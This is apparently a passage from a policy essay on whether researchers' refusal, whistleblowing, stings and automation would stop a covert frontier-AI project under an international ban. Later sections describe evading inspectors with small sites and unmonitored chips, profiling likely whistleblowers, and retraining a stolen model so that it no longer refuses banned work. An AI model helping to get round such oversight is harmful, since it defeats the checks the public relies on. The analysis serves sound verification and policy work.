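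Some capable researchers also work at consultancies, where few recruiters look. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) used online CVs to estimate that 403 consultancies, with about 3.3 million employees in total, employ about 1,100 people able to do technical machine-learning research, with a plausible range of 250 to 3,200. They also gave eight organisations a three-day research task. Three did it very well, two earned a conditional recommendation and three fell short. Even the best firms preferred an outside senior researcher to set the direction. A covert project might therefore find many of its staff outside the leading companies, but it would still need a few people from the critical group to lead them.

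### When a project would run out of people

Suppose that P people could do the work, the project needs N of them, and a share r would refuse any offer. That leaves P(1 − r) willing candidates, so the project cannot fill its posts if

r > 1 − N/P

A project that needs 200 people from a pool of 5,000 could fill every post unless more than 96% of the pool refused. If it needs 100 of 500 critical people, the threshold is 80%. If there are only 150 such people, as Luan suggested, and the project needs 50 of them, the threshold falls to 67%.

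No survey suggests that refusal would reach these levels. In the 2019 survey, 55% of researchers said they would avoid working on autonomous weapons. If the same share refused to join a covert AI project, 2,250 people would remain in the pool of 5,000 and 225 in the pool of 500. Either number is more than twice what the project needs.

But a state cannot recruit freely from the whole world. The credits for the three Chinese models together contain 544 names. If a Chinese project needed 200 people and could hire only from that list, it would fail once 63% refused. China has other capable companies, so the real threshold would be higher. An American project faces similar limits. If citizenship rules, background checks and a remote site ruled out four-fifths of a pool of 5,000, a project with 200 posts would fail once more than 80% of the remaining 1,000 refused.

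The formula also treats candidates as interchangeable. It gives only the point at which recruiters run out of qualified people, but the work could suffer well before then if the best candidates refused.

### When somebody would report it

To hire N people when a share r refuses, recruiters have to approach N/(1 − r) people. On average they will collect this many refusals:

N × r/(1 − r)

If each person who refuses has a probability p of reporting the offer, and they all decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is

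(1 − p)^(N × r/(1 − r))

The table below gives that chance for a project hiring 200 people. The values of p are guesses.

| Share refusing | Number of refusals | Stays secret if p = 0.1% | Stays secret if p = 1% | Stays secret if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 98% | 80% | 32% |
| 30% | 86 | 92% | 42% | 1% |
| 50% | 200 | 82% | 13% | almost 0% |
| 80% | 800 | 45% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

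If each refusal has a 1% chance (p) of exposing the project, the project has an even chance of staying secret after 69 refusals. It would receive that many if 26% of candidates refused. At that refusal rate, a pool of 5,000 would still contain 3,700 willing people. Refusals would therefore threaten the project's secrecy long before they threatened its staffing.

People who decline for ordinary reasons also learn that somebody is hiring. Schons and colleagues approached 97 companies about a legal, paid engagement and ended up with five they could recommend. Most of the others never replied, did not apply or dropped out. If 10% of a covert project's candidates refused on principle and another 40% refused because of the location or pay, as many outsiders would know of an offer as if 50% had refused on principle. Those who merely disliked the location would probably be less inclined to report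 the offer.

History is little help in estimating p, the chance that a scientist who refuses or leaves will expose the project. None of the seven scientists who refused to work on the atomic bomb or left the project is known to have exposed it. But even if each had had a 20% chance of doing so, there would have been about a one in five chance that all seven kept quiet. They also had no inspectors to tell, and most of them wanted the Allies to win.

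Evidence about whistleblowers suggests that p may be low for people who never join. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined well-known cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 90% understood the general scope of the wrongdoing. A candidate who says no at the first meeting is an outsider who may know very little. But at least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to act partly for moral reasons, so people who refuse on grounds of conscience may be unusually willing to report. Rewards and protection could also raise p, since more than half of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The sample contains only people who reported, so it cannot show what share of witnesses stay silent.

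An offer exposes a project only if the recipient recognises it for what it is, tells someone and is believed. If the chances of these are 20%, 10% and 50%, then p is 1%. Someone with no documents might not be believed. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay about how a company might hide rapid AI progress, predicts that the public would dismiss many such warnings as hype. Inspectors would take them more seriously. But under the MIRI draft, a challenge inspection needs consensus on a council that includes both the United States and China, so either government could apparently block an inspection of its own site, though the other's intelligence agencies could still investigate.

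The table leaves out reports by people who accept a job on the project. They know far more about it than those who refuse, and they have years in which to change their minds. If each of 200 employees had a 0.1% chance of reporting the project in any year, there would be only a 14% chance that all of them stayed silent for ten years. The rate was much lower in the Soviet germ weapons programme. If it employed 2,000 researchers on average, they worked for some 36,000 person-years before the first of them defected, which implies an annual chance of about 0.003%. Few of them, however, could leave the country.

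### Screening, cover stories and shared loyalties

The calculation assumes that recruiters choose candidates at random, but real recruiters would try to avoid people likely to refuse. Suppose half the pool would refuse, and a fairly crude background check classifies four people out of five correctly. If recruiters approach only those who pass, 20% of the people they approach will refuse instead of 50%. The expected number of refusals drops from 200 to 50, and with p at 1%, the chance that the project stays secret rises from 13% to 61%.

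Managers and former teachers could supply the information, as one of Alibek's teachers probably did, but each of them would then know that someone was asking about a researcher. Software might gather it more discreetly. The essay on secret intelligence explosions suggests that a company could use AI to profile its employees and keep likely whistleblowers away from sensitive work. A government with access to researchers' messages could profile them in the same way before approaching anyone.

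A good cover story lowers p and postpones some refusals. A researcher who accepts a job in medical AI and later discovers its real purpose may object then, with much better evidence than someone who turned down a vague offer. But by then the project may control where the researcher lives and whom they can call. Recruiters who use cover stories are betting that a few well-informed objectors will be easier to contain than many poorly informed ones.

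The result also depends on the assumption that people decide independently. Candidates from the same country, university or company may share a loyalty that makes all of them likely to keep quiet, or a fear that makes all of them likely to talk. If recruiters do not know whether p, the chance that a person who refuses will talk, is zero for everybody or 2% for everybody, and think the two equally likely, the average is still 1%. But the chance of secrecy after 200 refusals is about 51%, compared with 13% when people decide independently. A government that hires only its own citizens gives up part of the talent pool, but may gain a group whose members are all reluctant to inform on their country.

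In a small profession, people can also influence one another's decisions in ways that hurt the project. To fill 100 posts from a group of 500 critical people when half refuse, recruiters would have to approach 200 of them, or 40% of the group. Many would know one another, and two friends who had each received a puzzling offer might compare notes and work out what the offers were for.

### How far a ban would cut the effort

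Scher informally estimates that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10% of its former level. A covert project might be hard to staff if so little work continued, but the estimate covers total effort, including money, so it doesn't settle the question. Scher also calls it speculative and sensitive to how credible enforcement is.

The estimate also depends on legal, financial and social pressure, not only on researchers' consciences. Scher expects the research to become a crime, perhaps with prison sentences, and points out that people and companies usually obey the law partly because they fear being caught. Investors would withdraw for the same reason. Social stigma would add to the pressure, but the estimate does not separate its effect from the others. Much of the predicted fall would come from people who had no moral objection but could find nobody to fund or employ them.

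The estimate is more plausible for companies and independent researchers than for a secret state programme, which could replace the lost investment with public money and shield its staff from prosecution and stigma.

Even if the estimate is right, a dangerous project would still be possible. Between 1 and 10% of the work of 5,000 people is the work of 50 to 500, and a full team might need 200. That much effort would probably achieve little if it were scattered across small groups around the world, but it could be enough in one well-equipped project.

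To counter official recruiters, Scher proposes that world leaders publicly declare that taking part in banned research is a serious offence, even under a superior's orders, and encourage people to report such orders. The precedent is a 1973 directive in which James Schlesinger, then head of the CIA, told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A recruit who had heard such a declaration would have reason to doubt an officer who claimed the work was authorised. The declaration would help less if the leader who made it later approved the project privately and the recruit could confirm the approval.

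### How sting operations would deter recruits and recruiters

Police already use stings against drug dealers, terrorists and people trying to buy materials for weapons of mass destruction. Scher proposes that under an AI ban, investigators pose as recruiters, and also as buyers of computing power to catch chip owners willing to supply a secret project.

A researcher tempted by an illegal offer would have to consider that it might be a trap. Say that the job is worth G to them, a conviction would cost them L, and a share s of all such offers are fake. Accepting makes sense only if

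(1 − s) × G > s × L

or, rearranged, if s is less than G/(G + L). Someone who thought a conviction nine times as bad as the job was good would decline once one offer in ten was fake. A project that approached 400 people to hire 200 would be making 400 real offers, so investigators would need to make only about 45 fake ones to the same sort of people. If secret projects were rare, most illegal offers that researchers received might be fake, and the deterrent would be stronger still.

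Stings would also encourage honest researchers to report offers promptly, since any offer might be a test and silence could look suspicious later. In the earlier example, raising p from 1% to 5% cuts the chance that the project stays secret from 80% to 32%, even when only one candidate in ten refuses. Encouraging reports may be the more valuable effect of stings, because it works against a real project even if investigators don't know it exists.

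Recruiters would have to convince wary candidates that the offer was genuine. They could introduce them to a known official, show them the site or name colleagues who had already joined, but any candidate who then refused would have concrete evidence to report. Alternatively, they could recruit only through trusted friends, which is safer but slower and reaches fewer people.

Stings are weakest against a state that cheats. Foreign investigators would struggle to impersonate a researcher's own government, and the local police would take orders from the officials running the project. A dishonest government could also use stings to recruit staff, by making fake offers in the name of enforcement, learning who accepted and who reported them, and then quietly giving those who accepted a choice between prosecution and a real job. International inspectors would therefore need some control over who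 ran the stings and who saw the results.

Stings could also punish people for agreeing to something that nobody would otherwise have offered them, and they would add to the mistrust that employment monitoring already creates. They would produce many reports of fake projects, so inspectors would need a quick and secret way to tell these from reports of real ones.

### Skills lost during a long ban

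If a ban lasted for decades, the talent pool would shrink as people retired or forgot how to do the work. The sociologists of technology Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in the 1990s. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which designers acquire through practice and by working beside experienced colleagues. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes a description of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". If a whole generation stopped designing weapons, its successors would have the documents but lack the judgement, and might have to rediscover much of the craft.

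Christopher Ford, a former American arms-control official quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the genie of nuclear knowledge ever be put back*, warned that a weapons laboratory's lost skills can be "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge and the dismantling of the institutions and equipment around the weapons among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

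An American experiment of the 1960s suggests that beginners can learn a good deal about weapon design from published sources. The weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified information. It chose them because they knew nothing about the subject, according to Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*. The physicists produced a credible design within a few years. However, they never had to make the materials or build the device, which are the stages where practical skill matters most.

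AI research leaves behind much more that people can copy. Someone who has kept a model's training code and data can run the training again years later on suitable hardware. Tacit knowledge matters more for choosing which small experiments to repeat at full scale and for rescuing a large run that has started to go wrong. These skills would fade without practice, though legal work on narrower systems would preserve some of them. So would paying former frontier researchers to do safer research, although such jobs also make people less likely to join a foreign programme. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, faced the same trade-off when it helped to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

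A long ban could make refusal by the most skilled people a serious obstacle, provided that AI systems had not learned to do their work. In a rough calculation, 5% of the remaining pool leaves each year and nobody replaces them. After 20 years, 5,000 people would shrink to about 1,800, and the refusal rate needed to leave a 200-person project short would fall only from 96% to 89%. But 500 critical people would shrink to about 180, and the refusal rate needed to stop a project that required 100 of them would fall from 80% to 44%.

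### AI systems in place of staff

That is already starting to happen. In the summer of 2025, Schons and colleagues gave their three-day research task to two leading AI models as well as to the eight organisations. The models failed all 16 attempts, scoring between 30 and 40%. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by October 2026 the company's agents were completing an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The two studies used different tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable, but OpenAI's estimated completion rate doubled in seven months.

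OpenAI could not have dismissed 46% of its researchers. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still regards people as central to the work. The agents needed more help with longer tasks. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that a person had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed. A covert project would have to keep people for whatever its agents did badly, including choosing which questions to pursue.

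The number of people a secret project needs is likely to keep falling, though it may be hard to say how fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a group that tests what AI systems can do, conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Inspectors might therefore not know whether a dangerous project needed 200 researchers or 20.

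Automation would help a covert project mainly by making it easier to hide. Cutting the team from 200 to 20 would raise the refusal rate needed to cause a shortage only from 96% to 99.6%. But if half the candidates refused, recruiters would receive 20 refusals instead of 200, and with p at 1% the chance of secrecy would rise from 13% to 82%. There would also be fewer employees who might change their minds later. The essay on secret intelligence explosions imagines a very small group of scientists directing thousands of AI workers, which cannot leave the building and whose memories the project can erase. It suggests that a company could move its junior staff to other teams to avoid a wave of departures that outsiders would notice.

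The project would first have to obtain a suitable model. Under a ban, companies would presumably monitor or block requests for help with forbidden research, so the project would need its own copy and unmonitored chips to run it on. Scher doubts that company security could stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model. The agreement could try to prevent such models from being built. Scher's example is a rule that would limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data and cap the model's scores on tests of AI research. Such a rule would not remove capable models that already existed, and Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

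Once AI can do the research, computing power becomes the main limit, because every additional AI worker runs on chips. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, and Udinmwen reports that some used up to $23,000. A covert project could copy its model for almost nothing, but it would need chips to run each copy and to carry out the experiments the copies designed. A state that could recruit nobody else might still speed up its research by adding chips. If it had few chips, even hundreds of eager scientists would soon have experiments waiting in a queue.

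Inspectors would then have to rely more on finding hardware than on watching people. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100 chips require, but may miss smaller ones. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer records. A project could avoid both satellites and informants by staying small, though its research would be slower. It would still need a few technicians to install and repair the machines.

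AI systems might also refuse to help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes building models that will not help to violate such agreements. Scher and Lisa Thiergart, who wrote the report in 2024, thought a few years of work would probably make this feasible for the models of that time, but that it might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. A state that had stolen a model could also retrain it to help. One successful round of retraining would change every copy the project ran, whereas human recruits have to be persuaded one at a time.
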